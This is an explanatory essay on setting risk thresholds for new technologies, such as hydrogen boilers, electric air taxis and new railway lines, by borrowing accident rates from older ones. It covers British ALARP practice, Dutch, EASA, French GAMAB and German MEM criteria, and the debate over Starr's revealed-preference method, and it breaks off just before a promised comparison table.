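# Setting risk thresholds for new technologies from the accident rates of older ones

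## The problem of setting a risk threshold without an accident record

A risk threshold is a stated probability or rate of a given harm above which a regulator does not accept a technology. Suppose a manufacturer asks for approval of a household boiler that burns pure hydrogen instead of natural gas. The boilers have run in a few trial houses for a winter or two, but never in a million houses for twenty years. The regulator still has to decide how many deaths a year would be too many.

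When a new technology has no accident record, regulators have mostly taken a rate of harm from something comparable that does have one, made it stricter or looser, and divided the result among the parts of the new product. Regulators of railways, drugs, medical devices and aircraft have all done some version of this, and there are now proposals for numeric thresholds for advanced AI. Most of the difficulty is in interpreting the numbers rather than calculating them.

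### The terms

A *base rate* is how often a harm has occurred in a known group, per unit of exposure. For example, the public's yearly risk of death from natural gas in British homes was 1 in 1,510,000 in the late 1990s, counting fire, explosion and carbon monoxide poisoning. The figure comes from *Reducing risks, protecting people*, a 2001 report in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains how it makes decisions.

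The *reference class* is the group used to calculate the base rate. Here it is the entire population of Great Britain, including people who have no gas supply. A class of only tenants whose landlords skip the safety checks would presumably give a much higher accident rate for the same fuel.

An accident rate counts harm per *exposure unit*, such as a year, an hour or a kilometre. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, compares the units used across industries. For a sailor who never leaves the engine room, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year is the same risk as about 1.1 deaths per 100 million hours, since a year has 8,760 hours. But the choice of unit can change how two risks compare. If two vehicles are equally dangerous per hour and one travels ten times faster, the faster one has a tenth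 of the risk per kilometre.

*Individual risk* is the yearly probability that the technology kills one particular exposed person. *Societal risk* is the frequency of accidents that kill a given number of people or more. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, illustrates the difference with a car whose technical faults have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a death each year. A buyer might well accept that, since Dutch traffic as a whole kills about 4 people in 100,000 a year. On average, 1,000 such cars would cause one death per century and 10 million would cause 100 deaths per year, although the risk to each owner is the same.

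Regulators often worry most about accidents that kill many people at once, so they set societal limits for them. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year.

### From a borrowed rate to a threshold

Two more terms complete the procedure. The *margin* is the factor by which a threshold is stricter or looser than the base rate it came from, so a margin of 0.1 makes it ten times stricter. *Apportionment* is the division of a threshold for a whole system among its components or failure types. With equal shares, the general formula is:

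**threshold for one component = base rate × margin ÷ number of components**

In an example with invented round numbers, the base rate for the boiler is one death per million people per year. The regulator wants the new boiler to be ten times safer, so the margin is 0.1 and the whole boiler may cause one death per ten million people per year. A failure of the burner, valve, pipework, leak sensor or flue can kill someone, so each of these five parts gets a fifth of the total, or one death per 50 million people per year.

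The threshold changes in proportion to each input. A regulator who starts from a group with ten times the death rate sets a threshold ten times looser for each valve, and the valve maker never sees why. The formula also assumes that the risks of the parts add up, and that the list of parts covers every way the boiler can cause a death.

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, the TAW, set thresholds this way. As TU Delft describes it, the committee started from a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, roughly that of young men in traffic. It then multiplied this rate by a policy factor for how voluntary and how rewarding the activity is. The factor is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for living behind a dike and 0.01 for living near a factory. For floods this gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year. A flood kills perhaps one in ten of the people it reaches, so the dike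 may have a yearly failure probability of up to 1 in 10,000.

The committee also proposed a limit on the national death toll from each kind of activity, which has to be split among sites. The rule caps the expected number of deaths per year plus three times its standard deviation, a measure of how much the toll varies. For rare disasters the standard deviation is far larger than the expected number, so it determines the result. Each site's allowed yearly frequency of accidents killing *n* or more people is then a constant divided by *n*², and the constant is inversely proportional to the number of sites. For 1,000 chemical sites and a policy factor of 0.03, the constant is 1 in 1,000. Each site may therefore have an accident that kills ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills a hundred or more at most once in 10 million years. These inputs reproduce the limit that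 Dutch authorities use for chemical plants, which makes the derivation look tidier than it is, because a different policy factor would have given a different limit.

### A norm or an estimate

A regulator can use an older technology's accident rate as a norm, reasoning that if people tolerate that much danger from something similar, it is fair to ask them to tolerate it from the new technology. The regulator can also use the rate to estimate how dangerous the new technology is, because two technologies that work in much the same way are probably about as dangerous. These uses are easy to confuse because the number may be the same in both.

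The gas figure can serve as a norm for the hydrogen boiler more or less unchanged, since it is the total risk that households have lived with from a very similar appliance. But it is wrong as an estimate of the hydrogen boiler's own risk. Burning pure hydrogen produces no carbon monoxide, so carbon monoxide poisonings should be excluded. The number of explosions may have to be raised, because hydrogen ignites over a much wider range of mixtures with air than natural gas does.

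The best reference class for a norm may therefore be a poor one for an estimate. A norm needs a comparison that matches in who bears the risk, whether they chose it and what they get in return. Spouge and Skjong say that regulators who copy a limit from another industry are judging that people find risks similarly acceptable wherever they have little or no control over them. An estimate needs a comparison with similar hardware that fails in similar ways, so an industrial hydrogen plant might be more useful than anything in a kitchen. HSE's advice on accident data applies to estimates. Too small a sample can mislead, too wide a sample includes accidents that developed differently, and data from a long run of years may include equipment that nobody makes any more.

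Several errors come from confusing the risk threshold with the estimate of a new technology's risk. The crudest is to use the same number for both. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold for a new boiler at the death rate for gas appliances, and the manufacturer then argues that the boiler is safe because similar appliances cause deaths at that rate. The boiler passes without anyone having learned anything about it.

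A subtler error is to infer from accident statistics that people accept a risk. The Dutch committee did this openly. It assumed that accident statistics result from a long social balancing of costs and benefits, and so reveal what society finds acceptable, an approach known as revealed preference. The approach has some merit, because a country that would not tolerate its road deaths could lower its speed limits. But people can object to a risk even when the death rate is low. The British public objected to gas deaths although the risk, at 1 in 1,510,000 per year, was already below the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. They objected because some of the dead were tenants whose landlords had saved money by skipping a safety check, and HSE responded with firm enforcement. Similarly, after four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing even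 though the historic death rate for such activities was low.

HSE's limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths has a better claim to be a norm, because it is based on a numerical risk that people with the authority to accept it had accepted. The limit goes back to studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE says the limit applies directly to major industrial installations but may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

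A regulator might apply a factor of ten to a norm because people deserve more protection from a risk they did not choose, or to an estimate because the analyst may be wrong by that much. A regulator with both concerns needs both factors. If there is only a single "safety factor of ten", everyone can assume it covers whichever concern they had in mind.

### Fixed thresholds and the duty to keep reducing risk

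Under a fixed threshold, work to reduce risk can stop once the risk is below a set number. The duty to keep risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) has no such stopping point. The operator has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost too much for what it achieves. In British case law, "too much" means grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a better valve would add £2 to the cost of each of a million boilers and prevent one death. The total cost would be £2 million, twice HSE's 2001 benchmark of about £1 million for preventing a fatality, so the valve would fail a plain comparison of costs and benefits. Under the ALARP duty, the manufacturer would probably still have to fit it, but probably not if it added £200 per boiler.

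The British framework, known as the tolerability of risk, uses both ideas. Two fixed limits mark off three regions, and the duty does most of its work in the middle one. HSE sets the boundaries for individual risk as follows:

| Region | Yearly risk of death | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Ruled out whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
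| Tolerable | Between the limits | Allowed if the residual risk is ALARP and the operator reviews it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, though the legal duty still applies |

*Residual risk* is what remains after all safety measures are in place. In the middle region, it is tolerable only if it is ALARP. The consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues also set this condition in their paper *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

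HSE first wrote the framework for nuclear power stations, in 1988. By the revised edition, regulators were applying it to other major industrial risks, though not always with the same limits. The upper limits rarely affect decisions, because actual risks are usually well below them. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and fishing (sea fishing excluded) and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both far below the workers' limit of 1 in 1,000. Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen (2015), in *Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry*, accordingly describe such limits as outer bounds on the ALARP process. Their comparison also shows that there is no single agreed norm. For people living near industrial plants, the maximum is 1 in 10,000 per year in Britain, 1 in 100,000 in Flanders and Hong Kong, and 1 in a million in the Netherlands. These limits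 differ partly because legal systems treat the ALARP duty differently. A limit can be higher if the law still requires risks below it to be reduced.

McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported that in July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was proposing to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" but retain its maximum doses. Under a dose limit alone, a plant at 90% of the limit and a plant at 5% of it are equally compliant. The commission's replacement would still treat them somewhat differently, because it would require stricter protection as workers' doses approach the limit.

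Britain is keeping the duty but trying to define it more clearly. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that in 2011 the country's highest court heard the gross disproportion test called "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", and that in 2025 a government-commissioned review proposed replacing it with a test of what is proportionate. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate" and an expert panel to define the three regions for nuclear sites. They complained that the sector had become too cautious, citing a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site, which is under 1% of what the average person in Britain receives from all sources. The panel was due to report by June. According to Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory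 overhaul*, clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September. Ministers left the framework itself alone, and HSE said in 2025 that it had no intention of changing the principles.

### Three tests of a borrowed threshold

HSE tells its own staff to go back to a decision after a suitable interval and check whether it had the intended result. For a threshold that began as somebody else's accident rate, three questions are worth asking:

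1. **Was the threshold kept, tightened or dropped?** Survival is weak evidence on its own. Regulators may keep a number because it works, or because nothing ever comes near it, as with the British limit for workers.
2. **Did results in service meet it?** This needs enough use to count the harm, in the same exposure unit as the threshold. If the hydrogen boiler's limit is one death per ten million people per year, a town of 100,000 people with no deaths after five years has shown almost nothing. At exactly the permitted rate, that town would expect one death in a century.
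3. **Did the worst harms come from causes that the baseline had counted?** The gas record includes fires, explosions and carbon monoxide. If hydrogen turned out to make a common type of pipe brittle after fifteen years, the deaths would come from something that was never in the borrowed rate, and neither the margin nor the division among parts would have allowed for it except by luck. The boiler could meet its threshold for all of those fifteen years first.

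## Choosing the harm, the unit and the technology to compare with

Before using an accident rate to set a threshold, a regulator has to decide which harm to count, which unit of exposure to divide it by, whose risk matters and which older technology to take the rate from. Each choice can change the threshold by a factor of ten or more, but the term "base rate" doesn't specify any of them.

Electric air taxis illustrate these choices well. These small, battery-powered aircraft have several rotors, take off vertically and carry a few passengers on short flights, often over cities. They have almost no accident record in passenger service, and they resemble helicopters, small aeroplanes, airliners and ordinary taxis in different ways. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, still had to set a threshold for them.

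### Which harm

Regulators usually count deaths, because deaths are hard to overlook or define away, but definitions of a catastrophic failure still differ. *Special Condition VTOL* (Tauszig, 2024) quotes several conflicting ones from one guidance document for helicopters. One covers any structural failure that causes death or severe injury, and another covers being unable to land safely without engine power. Under EASA's air taxi rules, a failure that kills one person is catastrophic if the aircraft carries paying passengers or flies over a city. For other flights, the definition refers to multiple deaths.

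A count of deaths also leaves out injuries, and including them means deciding how to weigh them. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite an example from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found the study of acceptable risk. In Starr's example, a society that puts individuals first considers it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, though the number of lost days is the same.

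### Journeys, hours and kilometres

The choice of exposure unit can reverse a ranking. These were the death rates for travellers in Britain between 1990 and 2000:

| | Deaths per billion journeys | Deaths per billion hours | Deaths per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 4.3 | 11.1 | 0.4 |
| Rail | 20 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Car | 40 | 130 | 3.1 |
| Air | 117 | 30.8 | 0.05 |

Air travel is the safest of the four per kilometre, about level with rail per hour, and the most dangerous per journey, at nearly three times the rate for cars. Converting between the units takes one multiplication:

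**deaths per hour = deaths per kilometre × average speed**

**deaths per journey = deaths per kilometre × average journey length**

The figures imply that the average journey was about 2,300 km by air and about 13 km by car, which is why the ranking of air and road reverses when risk is measured per journey instead of per kilometre.

The right unit depends on what stays fixed when people switch vehicles. Someone who has to get from London to Edinburgh will cover the distance either way, so kilometres make sense. For someone who commutes for an hour a day and would move further out if the commute got faster, hours are probably the better unit. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, prefers hours for aviation because time of exposure "relates best to our lives".

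Neither unit suits flying very well. Most of the danger to airline passengers comes during take-off and landing, so a short flight carries nearly as much risk as a long one. Suppose an air taxi had the same death rate as British air travel in the 1990s, 117 per billion journeys. If each journey were 18 km, that would be 6.5 deaths per billion kilometres, about twice the rate for cars. The manufacturer could truthfully say the air taxi was as safe as an airliner per journey, even though it would be more dangerous than driving per kilometre.

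### Whose risk

EASA's *Introduction of a regulatory framework for the operation of drones* (2022) models a fleet of 150 two-seat air taxis in one city, each making 31 flights a day on 300 days a year. Each flight covers 18 km in 18 minutes. If the aircraft only just met EASA's reliability requirement, system failures would cause about 0.02 fatal crashes a year, or roughly one every fifty years. With two people on board, that is 0.04 occupant deaths a year.

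The expected toll on the ground is much larger. EASA put it at 0.2 deaths a year in a thinly populated city, 1 in a medium one and 5 in a dense one, which is 5 to 125 times the expected deaths among occupants. These estimates are rough. The agency calls them optimistic because they count only crashes caused by random system failures, but they also assume that a crash kills everyone within an area of 2,450 square metres. The dense-city figure implies 250 deaths on the ground per crash, whereas the agency's commentary mentions 5 to 10, and possibly many more in dense areas. Even at five per crash, a threshold based only on passengers would leave out most of the deaths.

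The comparison changes when risk is measured per person. A commuter who takes 400 flights a year spends 120 hours in the air. EASA's estimate for this service is 50 deaths per billion passenger hours, which gives the commuter a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 170,000. If the medium-density city has a million inhabitants, one death a year on the ground gives each of them a yearly risk of 1 in a million. The commuter's yearly risk is therefore about six times the resident's. Per hour of exposure, it is more than 400 times the resident's, because the resident is exposed all year round.

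### The reference class problem

An air taxi is an aircraft, a vertical-takeoff aircraft, a battery-powered vehicle and a vehicle that carries paying passengers, and each of these groups has its own accident rate. Accident data can show how often the members of each group crash, but not which group is the right comparison for the air taxi. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

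Narrower comparison groups have more in common with the new product, but they contain fewer accidents. The narrowest group, the new model flown by the operator in question, has none when the regulator has to decide.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish estimating a single probability from making predictions about very many cases at once, and argue that the reference class problem can be resolved in the large-scale case. That helps an insurer with a million drivers, but a regulator with one new type of aircraft and no accidents still has the single-case problem. When the regulator is setting a standard rather than estimating a risk, better statistics would not settle which class to use, because that choice is partly a judgement about what passengers and bystanders are owed.

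The choice of comparison technology can greatly change the safety requirement, as European aviation rules show. For a small aeroplane with two to six passengers, the accepted probability of each catastrophic failure is 1 in 10 million per flight hour. For a small helicopter certified to keep flying after an engine failure, it is 1 in a billion, as Tauszig shows in a comparison of the two rulebooks. A four-passenger air taxi would therefore have faced a requirement a hundred times stricter if classed as a helicopter of this kind than if classed as an aeroplane.

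### How far apart the thresholds for air taxis lie

Death rates are well known for cars and airliners but harder to establish for helicopters. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) lists 82 fatal accidents and 191 deaths in all helicopter operations from 2014 through 2023, but calculating a rate also requires flight hours. If we assume a round figure of a million flight hours a year for the fleet, there were 8.2 fatal accidents per million hours. If such accidents kill everyone on board, which overstates the toll somewhat, an occupant's risk is about 8,200 deaths per billion hours.

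The table applies the EU death rates that EASA compiled to the fleet of 150 air taxis. It shows how often the fleet could have a crash that kills both occupants before exceeding each rate.

| Rate taken from | Deaths per billion passenger km | Deaths per billion passenger hours | One crash allowed every… (matching per km) | One crash allowed every… (matching per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.06 | 27.4 | 660 years | 87 years |
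| Rail | 0.10 | 5.7 | 400 years | 420 years |
| Bus or coach | 0.23 | 6.4 | 170 years | 370 years |
| Car | 2.67 | 95.4 | 15 years | 25 years |
| Helicopter | – | about 8,200 (assumed hours) | – | 3 to 4 months |

When matched per hour, the helicopter threshold is about 300 times looser than the airline threshold, and it would still be about 60 times looser if helicopters flew five times as many hours as assumed. The airline rate gives a stricter threshold than the bus rate per kilometre but a looser one per hour, so being "as safe as an airliner" is not always more demanding than being as safe as a bus.

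The helicopter figure also has a reference class problem. It combines private flying and low-level work, such as inspecting power lines, with passenger flights, which are presumably safer.

### What the European regulator chose

EASA first had to decide how to classify the new vertical take-off aircraft. According to its *Special Condition Vertical Take-Off and Landing (VTOL) Aircraft* (2019), the agency reviewed more than 150 designs and could not classify most of them as either conventional aeroplanes or helicopters. Applying whichever rulebook was closer to each design would have favoured some designs over others competing for the same passengers.

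In EASA's *SC-VTOL-01 Comment Response Document*, the German aviation authority objected to a separate category, arguing that an aircraft held up by rotating blades is technically a rotorcraft and that the helicopter rules were the better starting point. The helicopter maker Sikorsky warned that vehicles doing similar work in similar places could end up under two safety standards. EASA promised to bring in relevant parts of the helicopter rules but kept the separate category, because the older rules are based on assumptions that may not hold for air taxis, such as that they fly from runway to runway or can glide down after losing power. The new category covers aircraft that use more than two lift units for vertical take-off or landing.

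For air taxis that carry paying passengers or fly over cities, EASA chose the limit that already applied to large airliners and helicopters, which is one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure. To arrive at this limit, EASA examined the assumptions behind existing aircraft rules, including the idea that a small aeroplane can have a looser target because its systems are simple. That idea does not apply to air taxis, which have many motors and depend on advanced flight controls. EASA also modelled the services that manufacturers planned to run, and the two methods gave similar numbers.

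Tauszig gives the modelling results for flights within a city. At 1 in 10 million per failure, air taxis would cause 83 deaths per billion passenger kilometres, more than twice the rate for motorcycles and other powered two-wheelers. At 1 in 100 million, the figure would be 8.3, about three times the rate for cars. At 1 in a billion, it would be 0.83, between the rates for cars and buses.

EASA had commissioned a survey of 4,000 European residents, which led to a recommendation for a safety level equivalent to that of current aviation. In its 2022 proposal, EASA also thought it reasonable to assume that the public would not accept being much less safe than bus passengers. But 0.83 is more than three times the bus rate per kilometre, and measured per hour, the gap is nearly eightfold.

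The comparison is also uneven because the air taxi estimate covers only random system failures, while the bus rate covers deaths from every cause. Tauszig says operational causes are thought to raise the risk of conventional aircraft about tenfold. If the same factor applied to air taxis, they would cause 8.3 deaths per billion kilometres, three times the rate for cars. EASA expects real designs to do better than the minimum, and it has added other requirements, such as that no single failure may be catastrophic. It did not include their effect in the estimate, so the final rate could be higher or lower than the car's.

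Existing aviation practice seems to have determined the threshold, with the comparison to buses and cars serving mainly as a check. Tauszig is fairly open about this, saying that a stricter number would be desirable but that one in a billion is the state of the art and the analysis becomes difficult at smaller probabilities.

For mid-air collisions, EASA's objective is instead to match commercial helicopters flying under visual rules, because a few European heliports, such as those at Monaco and Issy-les-Moulineaux near Paris, already handle similar traffic near cities. That seems sensible, since helicopters are a good reference for the risk of hitting another aircraft, even if they are a poor one for battery fires.

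### Starr's evidence from past behaviour

Unlike EASA, which assumed what level of safety the public would accept, Starr tried to measure it. In a 1969 article in *Science*, he used American accident and economic statistics as evidence of what society had already accepted. The Dutch flood committee later used this revealed-preference approach.

Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in money. For an activity that people choose, such as skiing, hunting or private flying, the benefit was the average amount a participant spent on it. For something people cannot easily avoid, such as the electricity supply, it was the contribution to a person's yearly income. He then compared risk with benefit across activities and drew three main conclusions:

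- People accept risks from voluntary activities that are roughly 1,000 times as high as those they accept from involuntary activities with the same benefit.
- Acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit may be eight times as dangerous.
- The risk of dying from disease serves as a yardstick for other risks. About 1% of the population died each year, mostly from disease, which is about one death per million person-hours. Starr noticed that the death rates in many sports were close to this figure, as if people adjusted their courage to it.

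The factor of 1,000 is clearly relevant to air taxis, since passengers choose to fly and the people underneath do not choose to be flown over. But Starr's ratio compares risks per hour of exposure. Per hour, the commuter's risk in the example above is more than 400 times the resident's, which is not far from 1,000. Per year, the commuter's risk is only six times the resident's, and the resident seems badly protected. A regulator who applies the factor without specifying the unit could reach either conclusion.

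Starr also applied the method to nuclear power. He counted four deaths a year for each large conventional power station. If a nuclear accident caused ten fatal cancers in a population of a million, a nuclear station could have one such accident every two and a half years and cause no more deaths than a conventional one. Protecting the owners' investment would therefore require fewer accidents than protecting the public, because the plant had to last at least thirty years to pay for itself. The biologist Joshua Lederberg attacked this example in a *Washington Post* column in January 1970.

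Lederberg objected that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and that the calculation ignored fetal injury and genetic mutation. He added that a householder can pay for safer wiring but cannot buy protection from a nuclear accident. Starr replied within a week that he had meant to describe the historical balance between risk and benefit, not to advocate a criterion. He also said that analyzing deaths was only the first phase of a fuller study.

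He did later recommend numbers for nuclear power, which Khlaaf and West quote: an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, based on the routine risks of living, and a design target of 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. A regulator would still have to choose a level within the ten-thousandfold range between them.

### Objections and replies

Starr's method assumes that people accept the risks they live with. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, with colleagues, challenged this assumption in 1978. People may not know about a risk, or may have no affordable way to avoid it. A worker whose employer never mentioned that asbestos causes cancer did not accept that risk by turning up for work. Averages also don't show who benefits and who is exposed, and harms that take decades to appear are missing from the statistics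 when people make their choices. Thresholds based on current death rates would therefore build past injustices into the new standard.

The group tested the idea by surveying 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. The respondents judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said how much risk would be acceptable from each. They thought most current risks were too high and saw little relation between how risky an activity was and how much good it did. But the risk levels they called acceptable did rise with the benefits. On this evidence, Starr was right that people accept more risk in return for greater benefits, but wrong to infer how much more from accident statistics.

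Respondents also rated nine qualities of each risk, including whether it was voluntary, new, controllable or dreaded. Two dimensions, how much dread the risk inspires and how uncertain or unfamiliar it is, accounted for most of the variation. Both helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. This matters for air taxis because a crash into a crowded street is less familiar and more frightening than the same number of deaths on the roads.

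A survey of seventy-six members of one organisation is a weak basis for public policy, but when researchers repeated it almost forty years later with a more varied group of Americans, the ranking of risks had hardly changed and dread mattered more than before. A more serious weakness of surveys is that respondents give up nothing by their answers. They can ask for safer cars without paying for one, whereas a buyer who declines an optional safety feature gives up some protection. Starr's data at least come from choices that had real consequences for the people who made them.

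Another reply accepts that dread and novelty affect people's judgements but denies that they should affect policy. In *Risk Within Reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argue that society overreacts to improbable but striking dangers and to risks from frontier technologies, and does too little about voluntary risks such as driving and diet. On this view, a regulator who sets a stricter threshold for air taxis because they are frightening may use money that would save more lives if spent on road safety. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, questions that diagnosis and asks how it fits with a fair distribution of risk and with citizens' own choices. Accident data cannot resolve this disagreement, which is partly about whether fear is a mistake or a valid reason for a stricter threshold.

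Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed the research on both sides and doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold. That may be too pessimistic for a regulator who has to choose some number. Past behaviour can still show that a proposal is far outside what people have lived with, and surveys can show which features of a risk call for a stricter limit. Neither seems precise enough to set a threshold to within a factor of ten. According to Khlaaf and West, Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, so someone accountable to the public has to make the choice.

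### What makes a good reference class

A regulator can narrow the choice by checking five things:

1. **The causes of harm should be the same.** Helicopter records include collisions and hard landings but few fires in large propulsion batteries. Tauszig mentions two air taxi prototypes that crashed after a blade came off during a chain of failures. Where only some causes match, it is better to borrow a rate for those causes alone, as EASA did for mid-air collisions.
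2. **The same kinds of people should be exposed.** The bus rate in EASA's comparison covers people inside the bus, so it cannot supply a norm for people under a flight path. People who live near airports or chemical plants are a closer match.
3. **The benefit should be similar.** Patients may accept a risk from an air ambulance that a commuter would not accept to save twenty minutes.
4. **The counts should be reliable, for exposure as well as for harm.** Authorities record deaths fairly well but often estimate hours or kilometres. The hourly rates in EASA's comparison rest on average speeds published in 2003.
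5. **There should be enough events.** If accidents are independent, the random error in a count is roughly its square root. For 82 fatal accidents that is about 11%, but for four it is 50%.

The last condition often conflicts with the others, because the group most like the new product is usually the one with the fewest accidents. A regulator can then calculate a threshold from each of two or three plausible classes and publish them all. If the product passes every one, the choice of class does not matter much. In both units, the modelled air taxi fleet, with one crash in about fifty years, passes the test based on cars and fails the tests based on buses and airliners. If operational causes make crashes ten times as frequent, it fails the car test as well.

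## Using existing railways or everyday mortality as the baseline

A regulator approving a new railway can take the baseline from the accident rates of older railways or from everyday mortality. European engineers use both. The usual French rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "at least as good overall", compares the new system with an existing one. The German rule, *minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM), starts from the death rate of schoolchildren. Britain mostly relies on the duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). These differences became a problem when the EU wanted trains to cross borders without changing locomotives, because equipment that met one country's rule might not meet another's.

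### At least as good as an existing system

Under GAMAB, a new guided transport system, such as a railway or metro, must be at least as safe overall as any equivalent system already running. The base rate is the older system's accident rate, and the margin is 1.

Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk acceptance criteria*, explain the GAMAB rule word by word. "Overall" means that only the total risk counts, so a designer may accept more fires in return for fewer collisions. They interpret "at least" as requiring continuous improvement, but that seems to read too much into the phrase, since a system exactly as dangerous as its predecessor is still "at least as good". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes GAMAB as requiring the new system to be better than the old one, which is a stricter rule. Even the literal version can become more demanding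 over time, because each safer line that opens becomes a possible comparison for the next.

The rule also doesn't specify whose deaths count towards the total. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2023) puts the German figures for 2004–2009 at about 8 deaths among passengers and 68 among level-crossing users per billion train-kilometres, counting each serious injury as a tenth of a death. If a new line had bridges instead of level crossings, its passengers could face nine times the old risk without making the total worse.

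Two railways that follow GAMAB can also get different answers. *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) describes how this happened with the European Train Control System, which supervises a train's speed and how far it may travel. Safety experts from the German and French railways each calculated a passenger's tolerable risk from past derailments and collisions, and attributed 2.5% of it to the control system. Their results differed widely. An independent committee examined the differences, and both sides then agreed on 2 dangerous failures per billion hours for each train. This limit was stricter than the German result and corresponded well to the highest safety level in the railway standards. It became a legal requirement, although it came from negotiation as much as from accident records.

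### From schoolchildren's deaths to a limit for trains

MEM needs no older railway. The calculation has four steps:

1. In developed countries, the death rate is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15. The rule puts it at 2 in 10,000 per year.
2. A person is assumed to be exposed to 20 technical systems at the same time, one of which is the railway.
3. Each system may contribute up to 5% of the rate in step 1, which gives 1 in 100,000 per person per year.
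4. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1.1 deaths per billion person-hours.

The baseline resembles Starr's disease yardstick but is about fifty times lower, because Starr used the death rate of the whole population. Starting from the safest age group also protects everyone else, because a limit that adds 5% to a ten-year-old's risk of death adds only about 0.1% to the average person's.

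The least well-supported input is the number of technical systems, which seems to have been chosen by convention rather than counted. With 50 systems and equal shares, the limit would be 4 in a million instead of 10.

Sources also disagree about which deaths are "endogenous". Knochenhauer and colleagues define them as deaths from natural causes, such as illness. On this definition, twenty systems at their limits would together double a child's risk of death. Haugen and Rausand define them as deaths from technology in a broad sense, including work, transport, do-it-yourself and sport. Twenty systems at their limits would then account for all the existing deaths. Both accounts use the figure of 2 in 10,000, but they can hardly both be right about what it measures.

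The hourly figure in step 4 can also mislead, because it spreads the yearly limit over every hour of the year. A commuter who spends 225 hours a year on trains would reach the yearly limit at 44 deaths per billion hours on board. For that commuter, applying the figure of 1.1 to time on board would make the limit about forty times stricter than the yearly rule requires.

*A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, 2016) describes how the signalling department of the Swiss Federal Railways uses MEM. The department estimates the total risk from a hazard and divides it among commuters, who are the heaviest users, and among train drivers. The limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for a passenger and 1 in 10,000 for a driver, who has more influence over whether an accident happens. The railway must reduce any risk above these limits whatever it costs, and it compares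 costs and benefits for risks below them. In the department's experience, passengers are usually within their limit, and railway workers are more often above theirs.

### Accidents with many deaths

Because a limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people die at once, the Swiss department gives large accidents extra weight when it compares costs and benefits. It multiplies the expected harm by 0.8 times the square root of the number of deaths. The factor is 8 for an accident with 100 deaths and 0.8 for an accident with one, so the large accident counts ten times as much as a hundred single-death accidents. Bianco and colleagues acknowledge that such weighting is controversial, but think railways need to agree on some way of handling it.

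Another approach is to set a limit on societal risk. Sykora, Holicky and colleagues (2018), in *Human Safety Criteria for Risk-Based Structural Design*, give the general form:

**frequency of accidents with N or more deaths ≤ a ÷ Nᵏ**

Here *a* sets the overall level and *k* sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as accidents get larger. With *k* = 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. With *k* = 2, as in the Dutch rule for chemical sites, it must be a hundred times as rare.

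Sykora and colleagues also report railway targets that Diamantidis and colleagues derived from Italian, Austrian and German accident records, assuming that the safety of the previous two or three decades was acceptable. The permitted frequency is 1 in a billion per train-kilometre for accidents with 1 to 10 deaths, 1 in 10 billion for 11 to 100 deaths, and 1 in 100 billion for 101 to 1,000 deaths. These targets require disasters to be rarer only in proportion to their size. The average number of deaths per accident in the three classes is 3, 30 and 300, so each class is allowed the same 3 deaths per billion train-kilometres.

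### One new line under both rules

Suppose a new line is 50 km long and carries 200 trains a day, each with 100 passengers who travel the whole way. That makes 3.65 million train-kilometres and 7.3 million passenger journeys a year. A regular commuter makes 450 of those journeys.

Under MEM, this commuter's yearly risk can be at most 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 45 million per journey. If every passenger faces the same risk per journey, the limit for the whole line is 0.16 deaths a year, or 44 deaths per billion train-kilometres.

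Under GAMAB, the risk threshold depends on the existing railway. The table uses the EU agency's passenger figures for Germany and Bulgaria and counts the agency's weighted injuries as deaths.

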